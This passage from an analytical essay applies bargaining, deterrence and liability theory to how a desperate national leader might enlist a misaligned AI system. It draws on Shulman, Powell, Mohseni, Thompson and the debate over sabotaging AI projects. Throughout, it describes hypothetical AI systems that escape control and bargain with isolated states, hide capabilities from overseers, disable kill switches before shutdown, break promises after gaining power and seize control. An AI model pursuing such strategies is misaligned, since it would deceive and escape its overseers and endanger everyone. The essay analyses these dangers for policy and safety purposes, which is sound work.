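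Investors with money elsewhere also have reason to object. Suppose a fund has 99 units invested across the economy and a stake in a failing lab that is now worth almost nothing. The lab could take a gamble with a 10% chance of raising the stake to 10 units and a 3% chance of a disaster that halves the fund's other investments. On average, the fund would gain 1 unit from the rise in its stake and lose about 1.5 from the disaster, so it should oppose the gamble. A founder whose whole fortune is in the lab would count only the gain. But founders often control the votes, and a fund with such broad holdings is unlikely to know how long the lab tests its models.

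Legal liability works best on companies with a lot to lose. Suppose that $50 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. For a company worth $200 billion, the tests save $500 million in expected damages, so they are worth the money. A company worth $2 billion can lose at most $2 billion, so the tests save it only $10 million and are not worth the money.

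Lawyers call the smaller company "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this problem, financial distress and the hope of a bailout among the things that can distort how much care a company takes. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised insurer they jointly own. The premium would make the smaller company pay for danger before an accident instead of afterwards, when it has no money.

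Amodei wants a federal AI law to leave existing liability intact, but says liability is not enough by itself. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. In an AI takeover, liability would be inadequate for rich companies as well as poor ones, because nobody could count on a court to collect the damages.

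## How ruin strengthens an AI system's bargaining position

A firm that must sell within a week usually gets a poor price, because the buyers know it can't wait. A president who is about to lose a war is in a similarly weak bargaining position. The example so far has treated the AI's offer as fixed, so the president could only accept or refuse it, but an AI system that knows how close the rebels are can demand more. It might ask for the whole treasury as well as the drones, or for control that continues after the war.

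### An offer to countries that are behind

Carl Shulman described this kind of exchange in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He supposed that the United States and its allies lead in AI, and that some of their systems are misaligned and have escaped control. These systems would contact governments that lag behind or have few allies, such as North Korea, China or Russia. The governments would provide workers and sites for server farms and robots that the AI systems would control. In return, the AI systems would give them the technology to catch up.

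An isolated state and an AI system without its own hardware can each supply what the other lacks. The AI system depends on whoever owns the computers, while the state may have land, power stations and workers but no advanced AI.

Patel wondered what government would be "stupid enough" to help an AI build a robot army, and hoped that even China or Russia would refuse such a "faustian bargain". He found it easier to imagine an AI tricking its helpers, perhaps by posing as a criminal gang looking to rent servers.

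Shulman answered that one might hope a government would refuse the AI's offer, but that the AI would have good arguments. A government that refuses can't stop another from accepting. The AI could also deliver some benefits immediately, which the government could verify. It could say that it had nothing against humanity, and that treating its helpers well afterwards would take few of its resources.

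The immediate benefits may be the most persuasive part of this reply, because a decision-maker can see within days whether a decoded message or a better supply plan is useful. But that usefulness is no evidence of what the AI will do with a server farm next year. The warning that someone else will accept has the same weakness as Tan's cancellation effect, because it justifies accepting only if refusal would hardly reduce the danger.

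Patel's objection is most convincing when applied to a government with a lot to lose. China's leaders, for example, have a huge economy and a nuclear deterrent, and could survive being second in AI. A government three weeks from defeat has much less reason to refuse to empower an AI it doesn't trust.

### Dividing the prize

In bargaining theory, each side's disagreement point is what it gets if there is no deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the two sides will choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains, each measured from that side's disagreement point. If both value every part of the prize equally, each side gets its disagreement point plus half of whatever is left.

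Let a joint victory be worth 1, and call the leader's disagreement point *a* and the AI's *b*. The leader's share is then

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) / 2

Suppose a leader and an AI bargain over a total value of 1. Each gets its disagreement point, which is what it would have without a deal, plus half of what remains. If the leader would probably survive without the AI, the leader's disagreement point might be 0.6 and the AI's 0.1. That leaves 0.3 to divide, so the leader gets 0.75 and the AI gets 0.25. If the leader faces ruin without the AI, the leader's disagreement point falls to 0, which leaves 0.9 to divide. The leader then gets 0.45 and the AI gets 0.55, although the AI offers the same help.

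An even split of the gain assumes that neither side can force the other to accept a final offer. In Powell's (2006) *War as a Commitment Problem*, a state that can do so offers its rival exactly what the rival could expect from war, and keeps everything the two save by not fighting. The next table shows the leader's share under each arrangement.

| Situation | Even split of the gain | The AI makes the final offer | The leader makes the final offer |
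|---|---|---|---|
| Leader at 0.6, AI at 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Ruined leader at 0, AI at 0.1 | 0.45 | almost 0 | 0.90 |
| Ruined leader at 0, AI facing shutdown at 0 | 0.50 | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| Ruined leader at 0, AI with another willing partner at 0.4 | 0.30 | almost 0 | 0.60 |

The AI is more likely to make the final offer because it can wait and the president can't. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) allows for cases between the columns by giving the AI a level of bargaining power, which reflects advantages such as patience and speed. If the AI can claim 90% of the gain instead of half, the stronger leader still gets 0.63, but the ruined leader gets only 0.09.

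Even a share of 0.45 may be too high for a leader whose main concern is staying alive. Suppose a quarter of the prize is worth half as much to the ruined leader as the whole prize, because the first part secures survival and the rest only adds power. Nash's rule then gives the leader 0.30, because someone who badly needs a small share will settle for one.

An offer of exile strengthens the president's bargaining position even if the president never leaves. Fighting on is worth 0.02 to the president, which gives the president a share of 0.46. If a neighbouring state offers a villa worth 0.25, that share rises to about 0.58, because the president can now credibly threaten to leave.

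The AI's share of the prize would mostly be control over computers, weapons and money, so a larger share would also make a takeover easier. Under the decision rule, a president with a *k* of 1 and a 20% chance of rescue by a loyal AI would accept up to an 18% risk of takeover. If a night attack had a 15% chance of saving the president, the limit would be 5%. An AI that makes the final offer can therefore ask a more desperate leader for more dangerous powers.

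#### When the AI is desperate too

An AI system may also have little to lose if its developers are about to shut it down or replace it. Shulman thought some systems might attempt a takeover early for that reason. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* argues that rivals add pressure too, because a group of AI systems grows stronger by waiting but risks losing resources to a rival group that moves first.

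If the AI's disagreement point falls from 0.1 to 0, the ruined leader's share rises only from 0.45 to 0.50. If the AI instead had another willing partner and loses it, the leader's share rises more, from 0.30 to 0.50.

But the president benefits from the threat to the AI only by finding out about it. The AI reads the army's reports, which show how quickly the front is collapsing. The president may not know that engineers abroad plan to delete the AI on Friday, and the AI has a strong reason not to reveal it.

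### What the promise is worth after the war

The president gets the agreed share only if the AI hands it over after the war, when the AI will control the drones and the network. The president therefore faces a commitment problem, like the one rebels face when they must disarm before a government keeps its promises.

Powell found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. A state that is weak now but will soon be strong must promise its rival a good share of future benefits. Once it is strong, it can do better by breaking that promise. The rival foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage. In Powell's model, peace fails when the shift in power in a single step is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could secure by force.

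Suppose that after the victory the AI would have a 90% chance of winning a fight with the president, and that the fight would destroy a fifth of the prize. The AI could expect to get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the original prize by fighting, so it has no reason to accept less. The president therefore can't count on more than 0.28, whatever the AI promised beforehand.

The leader whose disagreement point is 0.6 should therefore reject the AI's promise of 0.75. The president, who expects only 0.02 from fighting on, might accept even knowing that the AI will break its word, particularly if an AI takeover seems no worse than execution. Recognising a false promise is much less useful to the president than to Powell's declining states, because they can use force while they are still strong and the president has no such option.

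In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects commitment problems to be especially severe between people and AI systems because the systems keep improving, sometimes suddenly. A gradual shift of power leaves more room to adjust the terms of a deal. The president's deal shifts power suddenly even if the AI never improves, because handing over the drones transfers power to it.

The AI also has reason to distrust the president. If it defeats the rebels before it gets its server farm, the president could switch it off once the danger has passed. An AI that foresees this will demand control before the victory. With three weeks left, the president is under more pressure to hand over control first than the AI is to defeat the rebels first.

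A loyal AI would need control of the drones during the war but would have no reason to keep it afterwards. An AI that openly demands permanent power is therefore giving the president good evidence that it is misaligned. A cleverer misaligned AI would ask only for what the war requires and take the rest later. Open bargaining seems most likely when people already know that the AI has its own goals, as they would in Shulman's scenario. In other cases, the president may never realise that there were terms to negotiate.

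Patel compared the AI to Lyndon Johnson, who spent decades convincing southern segregationists that he was their ally. They helped him rise, and as president he did the opposite of what they expected. They were experienced politicians who had known him for years, whereas the president's engineers have had a few days with the AI.

An AI that needs more partners has some reason to keep its word, since other governments will watch how it treats its first partner. That reason weakens as the AI gains power, and disappears once it can get what it wants without anyone's agreement.

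### Safeguards that desperation weakens

The president could hand over control in small steps, and the engineers would check that the AI had delivered what it promised before each new step. Each step would shift only a little power, which makes a deal easier to sustain in Powell's model.

A misaligned AI would also behave well until it controlled enough of the army's systems to seize the rest. Suppose that takes 60%. A leader who is slightly behind might win the war after handing over 40%, too little for the AI to seize the rest, but one who is far behind might need to hand over 80%.

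The president won't know where the dangerous point is. Mohseni shows that if people would stop a highly capable AI, it has reason to hide its abilities, as long as it loses little by hiding them and the concealment is hard to detect. Aligned and misaligned systems both have this reason, so discovering the concealment wouldn't show which kind the president had. The president could also have too little time to investigate, since ten steps over two years would leave time to examine each one, but ten steps in three weeks would leave about two days for each.

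Another safeguard is to keep control of the hardware. Loyal soldiers could guard the building that houses the AI, with orders to cut the power if it disobeys. This threat works only if the president would carry it out.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) begins with a model in which an AI can trade for what it wants or steal it, and people can then punish the theft or tolerate it. If punishing the theft would harm people less than the theft itself, the AI expects punishment, so it trades. Otherwise, it expects people to tolerate the theft, so it steals.

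Switching off an AI that steals would only inconvenience a secure government, but the president would lose the war by doing it. If the AI takes a tenth of the treasury without permission, the president will probably tolerate it, and may tolerate the next theft for the same reason. Once the rebels are beaten, the president can switch the AI off without losing the war, so the AI has a strong incentive to disable the switch before then. If copies of the AI are already running abroad, as they could be in Shulman's scenario, the switch controls only one of them.

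The two sides will also find it hard to agree on a switch. Goldstein points out that an AI that accepts one becomes less powerful and can expect worse terms in every later negotiation. A president who needs an agreement by tonight may drop the demand for a switch.

Competition between AI systems could help more. If two equally useful systems each have a disagreement point of 0.1, they might bid against each other until the president keeps 0.9 of the prize. Mohseni agrees that competition raises people's share, though never above what their cooperation is worth to the AI.

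Finding and testing a second system takes time, however, and the best alternative may already be working for the rebels. The two systems might also cooperate against the president. Using one AI to guard another has a similar weakness. Mohseni models a population of AI systems that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. In one example, aligned systems leave people 20% of the resources, while misaligned ones leave nothing. If every guard is aligned, the guards catch 80% of misaligned systems and take half of what each caught system holds. If the guards come from the same population, misaligned systems die out when they start as less than half of it and take over when they start as more than half.

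Competition can also work against the president. If several desperate leaders can supply the same server farm, each has to undercut the others. Mohseni finds that identical suppliers end up with only what they would have had without a deal (their disagreement points), however badly the AI needs what they sell, so a ruined leader would get nothing.

### What a victorious AI might leave people

Once the AI has won and broken its promise, it still has to decide how to treat the people under its control. Mohseni and Thompson both assume the AI is powerful and doesn't care about these people, but they disagree about how much it would leave them.

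Mohseni distinguishes what people get when bargaining fails from what they had before AI existed. If an AI competes for land and energy, failed bargaining can leave people much worse off than they were before AI. A peaceful deal that everyone accepts may therefore still leave people poorer than if AI had never arrived.

In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. Suppose people need 0.3 of it to live as well as they did before. An AI that doesn't care about them will leave them that much only if their leverage is greater than 0.3. Leverage is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human help, plus the fraction that people could destroy if bargaining failed. If the AI would lose half its output without people, their leverage is at least 0.5, so a deal that preserves their old standard of living is possible. If it would lose a tenth and people could destroy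 another tenth, their leverage is 0.2 and no such deal exists.

Higher productivity alone doesn't change this calculation, because an AI's gains from human help grow along with everything else it produces. The danger comes from AI systems becoming more independent of people. Mohseni assumes that more capable systems will need people less and be harder for people to hurt, but doesn't derive this from the model. If people keep finding new work that AI systems need, human leverage could last.

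Thompson is more optimistic, even about an AI that no government can punish. Suppose such an AI could seize this year's entire output, worth 10, but people would then produce so little that it could take only 2 in each later year. If it took 6 a year instead, people would keep enough to go on working. Taking 6 every year is better for the AI if it values each year's income more than half as much as the previous year's. Thompson argues that an AI with no natural lifespan would probably be patient enough to do this, and would rule like a rational autocrat.

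Other AI systems could also restrain the AI, if people can move to the territory of one that takes less. An AI with only one chance to take what people produce might have to pay them in advance, because they can refuse to produce more than they need. In Thompson's account, the worst outcome requires that people can't punish or escape the AI, and that it cares little about the future.

Thompson's argument assumes that seizing everything leaves an AI with less to take in later years. Suppose the AI could run the farms and factories with robots and earn 7 a year. Seizing everything would then bring 10 now and 7 a year afterwards, which is better than 6 a year however patient the AI is. Thompson replies that an AI better than people at everything might still leave routine work to them to concentrate on harder problems. Mohseni answers that this shows only that people add something, and they also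 need to add more than it takes to support them.

Thompson's argument may apply better than Mohseni's in the first years after the president's victory, when an AI would probably still need most of the country's workers. If robots later replace those workers, Mohseni's argument becomes stronger. Thompson's conclusion also depends on the AI being patient, and an AI that expects a newer system to replace it may have little patience. Thompson warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term, as some safety researchers have proposed, could make a powerful one more destructive.

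Neither argument offers the president much protection. The AI needs engineers to run the power stations and farmers to grow food, but it could probably manage without a president. It might keep the president as a figurehead while officials and soldiers still obey familiar orders. That could be an improvement for a president who expected execution, even though the rest of the country would also have to live under the AI.

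### The conquistadors' allies

Shulman used the Spanish conquest of Mexico to show how people might help an outside power to rule them. Kokotajlo (2020) had compared the conquistadors with AI systems three years earlier in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Many of these allies resented Aztec rule. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties and gradually subjugated the allies too.

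Patel saw a similar pattern in India, where the British East India Company allied with some kingdoms against others and slowly gained control of the subcontinent. Kokotajlo imagines an AI version in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge.

The best-known of Cortés's allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered. According to the historian Charles Gibson's *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI* (1954), the Spanish kings granted the Tlaxcalans a long list of privileges, but many were purely honorary and others had little or no effect. The most important privilege exempted them from tribute, yet they paid tribute every year from 1521. Another excused them from forced work outside their province, but they still had to help build the cathedral in Puebla.

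But the decline was slow. Around 1550, Tlaxcala's native council was still vigorous and protected the province from Spanish intrusion. By the end of the century, the native population had fallen sharply and settlers had taken land. The council couldn't pay what it owed the king, its officials went to prison, and government stopped for months. Probably few of the people who made the alliance lived to see this, so a leader who cared only about their own lifetime might have judged the alliance a success.

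Native allies also did better than some of their neighbours. *Memories of Conquest* (Matthew, 2012) follows thousands of warriors from central Mexico and Oaxaca who joined a few hundred Spaniards in invading Central America in the 1520s. Those who settled in Guatemala became colonial subjects like the local Maya, but their descendants kept privileges that the Maya lacked.

These allies had advantages that the president might not have. The Spaniards wanted native labour and tribute, which gave them a reason to keep their allies alive and working. An AI that could replace human workers would lack that reason. The Tlaxcalans could also bypass the conquistadors and appeal to the king. According to the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture*, they kept their status by reminding the crown of their loyalty for centuries. After an AI takeover, the president would have no higher authority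 to petition.

The conquest may also be an unusual case, because smallpox killed many people on every side during the fighting. When readers raised the importance of disease, Kokotajlo at first limited the argument to times of chaos, but withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. This may be partly because the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean without help from plague, using local allies and usually about a thousand soldiers. But all these examples are successful conquests. France helped the American colonists defeat Britain in 1783 and never ruled them afterwards, partly because it had no army there large enough to do so.

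The Tlaxcalans are weaker evidence that ruin drives people into such alliances, because they had resisted the Aztecs for decades and were not about to fall. Gibson notes that they fought the Spaniards in 1519 and became their allies only after losing. The president, by contrast, would be inviting in an AI that had no army until the president supplied one.

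## Why threats fail against people with nothing left to lose

An AI takeover would spread beyond the president's country, so other governments have good reason to threaten any leader who might cause one. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes deterrence as making an action less attractive by attaching a penalty to it. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.) A threat works if the target expects that acting and being punished would be worse than holding back. Holding back leaves the president with a 2% chance of survival, so very few punishments would make acting look worse.

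### A penalty that changes almost nothing

Suppose the neighbouring states announce that they will execute any leader who enlists an AI. The president is considering a system that has a 20% chance of winning the war and staying loyal, and a 5% chance of taking over. In the other 75% of cases, the rebels win and shoot the president, so the neighbours can't carry out their threat. They probably couldn't after a takeover either. The threat matters only if the AI wins and stays loyal, and the neighbours would then have to capture a leader who has just won a war with its help.

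If they would manage this with probability *q*, enlisting is worth

*g*(1 − *q*) − *tk*

If *k* is 0.2, as it was for the earlier leader who faced execution, enlisting is worth 0.19 without the threat. With the threat and a *q* of 50%, it is worth 0.09, which is still much better than the 0.02 from fighting on. The threat deters the president only if *q* is above 85%.

A threat can also backfire. Outsiders can't easily see whether a government has enlisted an AI, so they may act on suspicion. Suppose the president's chance of survival is 12%. The neighbours hear rumours about the AI and cut off the army's ammunition, which lowers it to 2%. The break-even value of *k* for a system with a 50% takeover risk then rises from 0.16 to 0.36. A president with a *k* of 0.3 would refuse the AI before the embargo but accept it afterwards.

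### When the lesser crime already carries the maximum penalty

Criminal law has a version of this problem. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay that first appeared in 1970, explains why it is a mistake to punish every crime as severely as possible. Harsher penalties cost a state little, and deterrence depends roughly on the size of a penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. But if a minor assault and a murder both lead to execution, someone who has committed the assault has no legal reason to stop short of murder. The law then provides no marginal deterrence, which is the discouragement that comes from the extra penalty for a greater crime.

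The rebels already intend to shoot the president for conducting the war. Enlisting an AI would be a far greater offence against everyone else, but the rebels can't deter it by threatening death, because the president already faces that punishment.

Stigler also notes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because someone who expects punishment either way has less to lose by offending. This applies to the ammunition embargo. But he adds that states pursue serious offenders harder, so the expected penalty can rise even if the sentence stays the same. If the president might be able to hide abroad after an ordinary defeat, foreign police could promise to search much harder for a leader who had empowered an AI.

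#### Evidence from three-strikes laws

California's 1994 three-strikes law looks like a good test of whether threats fail against people with nothing left to lose. A person with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life for almost any further felony, so a violent crime often added little to the sentence. *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (Iyengar, 2008) used records of people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999. It compared people who had committed the same crimes in a different order, before and after the law changed. A burglary followed by a theft would supposedly count as two strikes, but the same crimes in reverse order would count as one.

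Among people facing a third strike, Iyengar estimated that the law reduced reoffending within two years by 14 percentage points, or 28%. But those who did reoffend were about 10 percentage points more likely to commit a violent crime. They committed more robberies and fewer burglaries and thefts. Iyengar recognised that the law might simply have deterred more of the non-violent offenders, leaving a more violent group.

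The comparison has a more basic flaw. Open Philanthropy's *The impacts of incarceration on crime* points out that ordinary theft never counted as a strike, whatever offenses came before it. Both people in the example therefore had one strike and faced the same sentence. If so, Iyengar's estimates can't show the effect of the longer sentence.

Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, compared homicides across states over time. They found that three-strikes laws were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. They attribute the increase to a few criminals who feared the long sentences and killed victims and witnesses to avoid resistance and identification. But the increase appeared in almost all of the 24 states with such laws, and Iyengar notes that most states outside California rarely used them. This is suspicious,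 because offenders would have to fear the laws far more than their use justified.

Crino, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, used a survey of American prison inmates and ranked their crimes on a 43-level scale of severity. Inmates had committed less serious crimes, on average, where sentences rose more steeply with severity. This fits the theory of marginal deterrence, but the logic of the theory is much stronger than the evidence about how many people act on it. The study left out everyone serving a life or death sentence, the people most like the president.

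### People who cannot pay for the harm they do

The small AI company that could lose only $2 billion in a $100 billion accident has the same kind of protection from civil law. The economist Steven Shavell analysed such cases in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. An injurer who can't pay for all the harm it might cause will take too little care, and will take up dangerous activities that it would avoid if it had to pay in full. It also has little reason to buy insurance, which would mostly protect its victims.

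How much care someone takes also depends on what the care would achieve. Suppose a company worth 10 could either halve the chance of an accident or reduce the damage from 100 to 50. Halving the chance saves the company some money on average, but reducing the damage saves it nothing, because an accident of either size would take everything it has. A judgment-proof leader might similarly try to make the AI more likely to win while doing nothing to limit the damage if it gets out of control.

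Courts can imprison people who are too poor to pay a fine, and Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* treats such non-monetary penalties separately from fines. But the president's liberty and life are already forfeit. The other common remedies, such as safety rules, minimum capital requirements and compulsory insurance, apply before an accident happens. The closest equivalent for an untrusted AI is to keep it from getting control of the drones.

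### Threatening to sabotage an AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for deterring dangerous AI projects, which combines punishment with prevention. It argues that a state can't safely ignore a rival's attempt to dominate AI. If the rival loses control of its system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. The paper concludes that states will sabotage such projects before they succeed, and that the expectation of sabotage should discourage states from starting them. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

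The attacks would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes the project likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes a state worse off even if the project succeeds.

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI programme, because it loses the programme if it stops voluntarily and loses little more if a rival destroys it. The state might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

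This objection is strong in the president's case. Suppose foreign saboteurs have a 90% chance of disabling the AI, after which the president fights on as before. Trying to enlist the AI is worth 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.037, which is still better than the 0.02 from fighting on without it. No chance of sabotage below 100% would deter the president, because a failed attempt leaves the president no worse off. If the attempt uses up drones that the army needs, and failure reduces the president's chance of survival to 0, the value of trying drops to 0.019, just below 0.02, and the president refuses.

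A threat of punishment reduces the takeover risk only if it deters the president, whereas sabotage can reduce it even if the president goes ahead. Saboteurs who succeed 90% of the time would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to several critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that saboteurs should reserve the most severe attacks for the most dangerous methods. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. A state that avoided this could keep the rest of its programme, so it would still have something to lose, which restores marginal deterrence. They also point out that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down.

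#### Can sabotage do more than delay?

MIRI doubts that sabotage would stop a superpower. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. If sabotage only delays a project, a state may have to threaten wider attacks to deter a rival, with a much greater risk of war. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

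Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile than this. Frontier development needs huge data centres that are hard to build underground, depends on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years, and takes place in laboratories with poor security.

The critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Developers can approach a recursion gradually, by letting AI do a little more of the research each month, so a rival may never see a moment that justifies a missile strike. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), states will also find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes. MAIM's supporters answer that states could demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs to see violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague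 threats can work too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reviews this debate and estimates about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months. The estimate multiplies a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that China would then act, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. These are one analyst's judgements, and Delaney treats them as largely independent, although China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to fight back.

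Some of the criticisms matter less for the president than for a superpower. A six-week delay would matter little to a superpower, but the president's war would be over by then. A small country might also have only one or two buildings that can run the AI. But the president doesn't need to train a new model. Running an existing one takes far fewer computers than training it did, so an intelligence agency watching for huge training runs might miss it. If the computers are in a third country, saboteurs would have to attack a state that may know nothing about the deal. They would also have to avoid damaging the engineers' controls while leaving the AI intact, because that would make a takeover more likely.

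Deterrence of this kind also relies on leaders knowing about it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". A president who has spent the past year in a bunker could easily miss the warning. States that see no way to stop a rival may also become desperate. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

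### What can still work

The next table compares several measures, using a *k* of 0.2 and the system with a 5% takeover risk. The last column assumes that the president chooses whichever option is worth more.

| What outsiders do | Value of enlisting | Value of holding back | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.19 | 0.02 | 5% |
| Threaten execution after defeat | 0.19 | 0.02 | 5% |
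| Prepare sabotage that works 90% of the time | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| Offer exile worth 0.25, which the president is 90% sure they will honour | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0% |
| Threaten, after defeat, something else the president values at 0.25 | about 0 | 0.02 | 0% |

An offer of exile works because it gives the president something to lose. Outsiders can then threaten to withdraw the offer if the president enlists the AI. Making such an offer believable is hard, but even a poor offer may deter the president more than a severe threat would.

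Promises can also help between states. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, and support this commitment by being open about their intentions and better protecting their own infrastructure. The plan depends on Mazarr's view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no state faces sudden subjugation. If one side expects to be powerless within months, the other's promise may not reassure it.

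The last row of the table shows that a penalty after defeat can be very effective if it targets something other than the president's life. Defeat follows in 75% of cases, so the president should expect to suffer the penalty. Losing anything the president values at more than about 0.23 would be enough. Threatening the president's children would be wrong and in most cases illegal, but a peace settlement could ban the president's party or end the autonomy of the president's home region if the president had used the AI. Such a threat fails if the rebels intend to do these things anyway, or if the president cares about neither the party nor the region.

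#### Deterring the suppliers

The president can't enlist an AI alone. Someone has to supply the model, rent out the servers or connect the system to the drones, and most of these people expect to survive, so the threat of later punishment can still deter them. Suppose a cloud company would earn $20 million from the president but has a 10% chance of being caught by regulators and losing business worth $5 billion. Its expected loss is $500 million, so a 10% chance of punishment is enough to deter it, while deterring the president would take a more than 85% chance of punishment after a victory.

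*Superintelligence Strategy* also includes measures to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors. MIRI would go further and restrict chip manufacture and large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily than a model's capabilities. Few companies make advanced chips, and unlike the president, they still have something to lose. These controls could still fail, because the president may already have enough chips or may get the AI from a supplier who is just as desperate.

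#### Would a great power step in first?

Leading powers have invaded small countries over much smaller dangers than an AI takeover. They also have a more selfish motive to prevent a takeover, which could kill or depose their own leaders, than to limit climate change, where each country suffers only part of the damage it causes. Only a few governments would have to agree to act, and they control most of the advanced chips. The American seizure of Maduro in January 2026 showed that a great power can reach a hostile president in his own capital.

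This is a strong reason to doubt that a small state could build up a dangerous AI over several years without interference. It is a weaker reason to dismiss a bargain that takes three weeks, because the great powers would have to discover the bargain, agree that the danger is real and prepare an operation before the rebels arrive. A nuclear-armed government such as North Korea's would be much harder to stop, and a rival great power might protect a smaller ally. AI might eventually let a small country match the great powers before they notice.

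The threat of early intervention can also make a leader gamble sooner. A president who expects foreign troops next week has a reason to empower the AI tonight. The great powers could reduce this risk by making clear that they will leave the government alone if it lets inspectors disconnect the system.

### Cornered leaders with terrible weapons

Leaders facing ruin sometimes hold back their worst weapons, which suggests that they are not impossible to deter. By 1945 Germany had produced about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies lacked, and several senior Nazis wanted to use it. Hitler never ordered its use on the battlefield, even in the weeks when he ordered the destruction of Germany's infrastructure.

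Fear of retaliation probably mattered earlier in the war. An adviser told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies might have nerve agents too, and Allied bombers could reach almost any German city. That fear is a less convincing explanation for his restraint in the spring of 1945, because by then he thought his people did not deserve to survive. Germany was also short of aircraft and fuel to deliver the gas, and using it would probably not have saved him. In the lottery's terms, *g* was close to 0, so his restraint is weak evidence of what he would have done with a weapon that might have won the war.

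Saddam Hussein is a better test case because he faced two very different enemies within a few months. Before the Gulf War of 1991, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam in a letter that Iraq would suffer terribly if it used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or supported terrorism against the coalition. Secretary of State James Baker told Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used such weapons against coalition forces, the goal of the war would change from freeing Kuwait to removing the Iraqi government. Iraq had chemical weapons and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents. It used none of them against the coalition, but its troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells.

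Bush's letter threatened the same vague punishment for all three acts, and Iraq destroyed the oil wells anyway. Baker's warning gave Saddam a specific reason to avoid the worst of the three. As long as he held back, the coalition's stated aim was to drive him out of Kuwait, so although he was losing the war, he could still hope to stay in power in Baghdad.

That March, after the ceasefire, rebels seized most of Iraq's provinces. They had no reason to leave Saddam in power and could not promise him safety, so his position was much closer to the president's. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that later investigated his weapons programmes, reported that government helicopters dropped bombs filled with the nerve agent sarin on rebels around Karbala. Officials had considered mustard gas but rejected it because its traces would linger while American troops were still in southern Iraq.

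## How much of the danger falls on everyone else

Saddam survived the uprising of 1991, and people around Karbala suffered some of the resulting harm. If the president enlists an AI, the people harmed could live anywhere. The danger to them is a risk externality, the part of a gamble's danger that falls on people other than the gambler.

A doomed leader with an *s* of 0.02, a *g* of 0.20, a *t* of 0.05 and a *k* of 0 gains 18 percentage points of survival by enlisting the AI, and loses nothing. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. If a takeover killed everyone, a 5% chance of one would mean an expected toll of about 410 million deaths. That figure averages a 95% chance of no takeover, in which nobody outside the war dies, and a 5% chance of a takeover that kills everyone.

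### How the toll depends on the takeover

A takeover might leave many people alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Redwood Research guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. AI systems with total power and no reason to keep people alive would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial growth. But sparing people would probably delay that growth by less than a month, so even slight concern for them might be enough for the AI systems to do so. Redwood Research put the chance of such concern at perhaps 85%, while a reader who found the reasoning sensible put it at no more than 10–15%.

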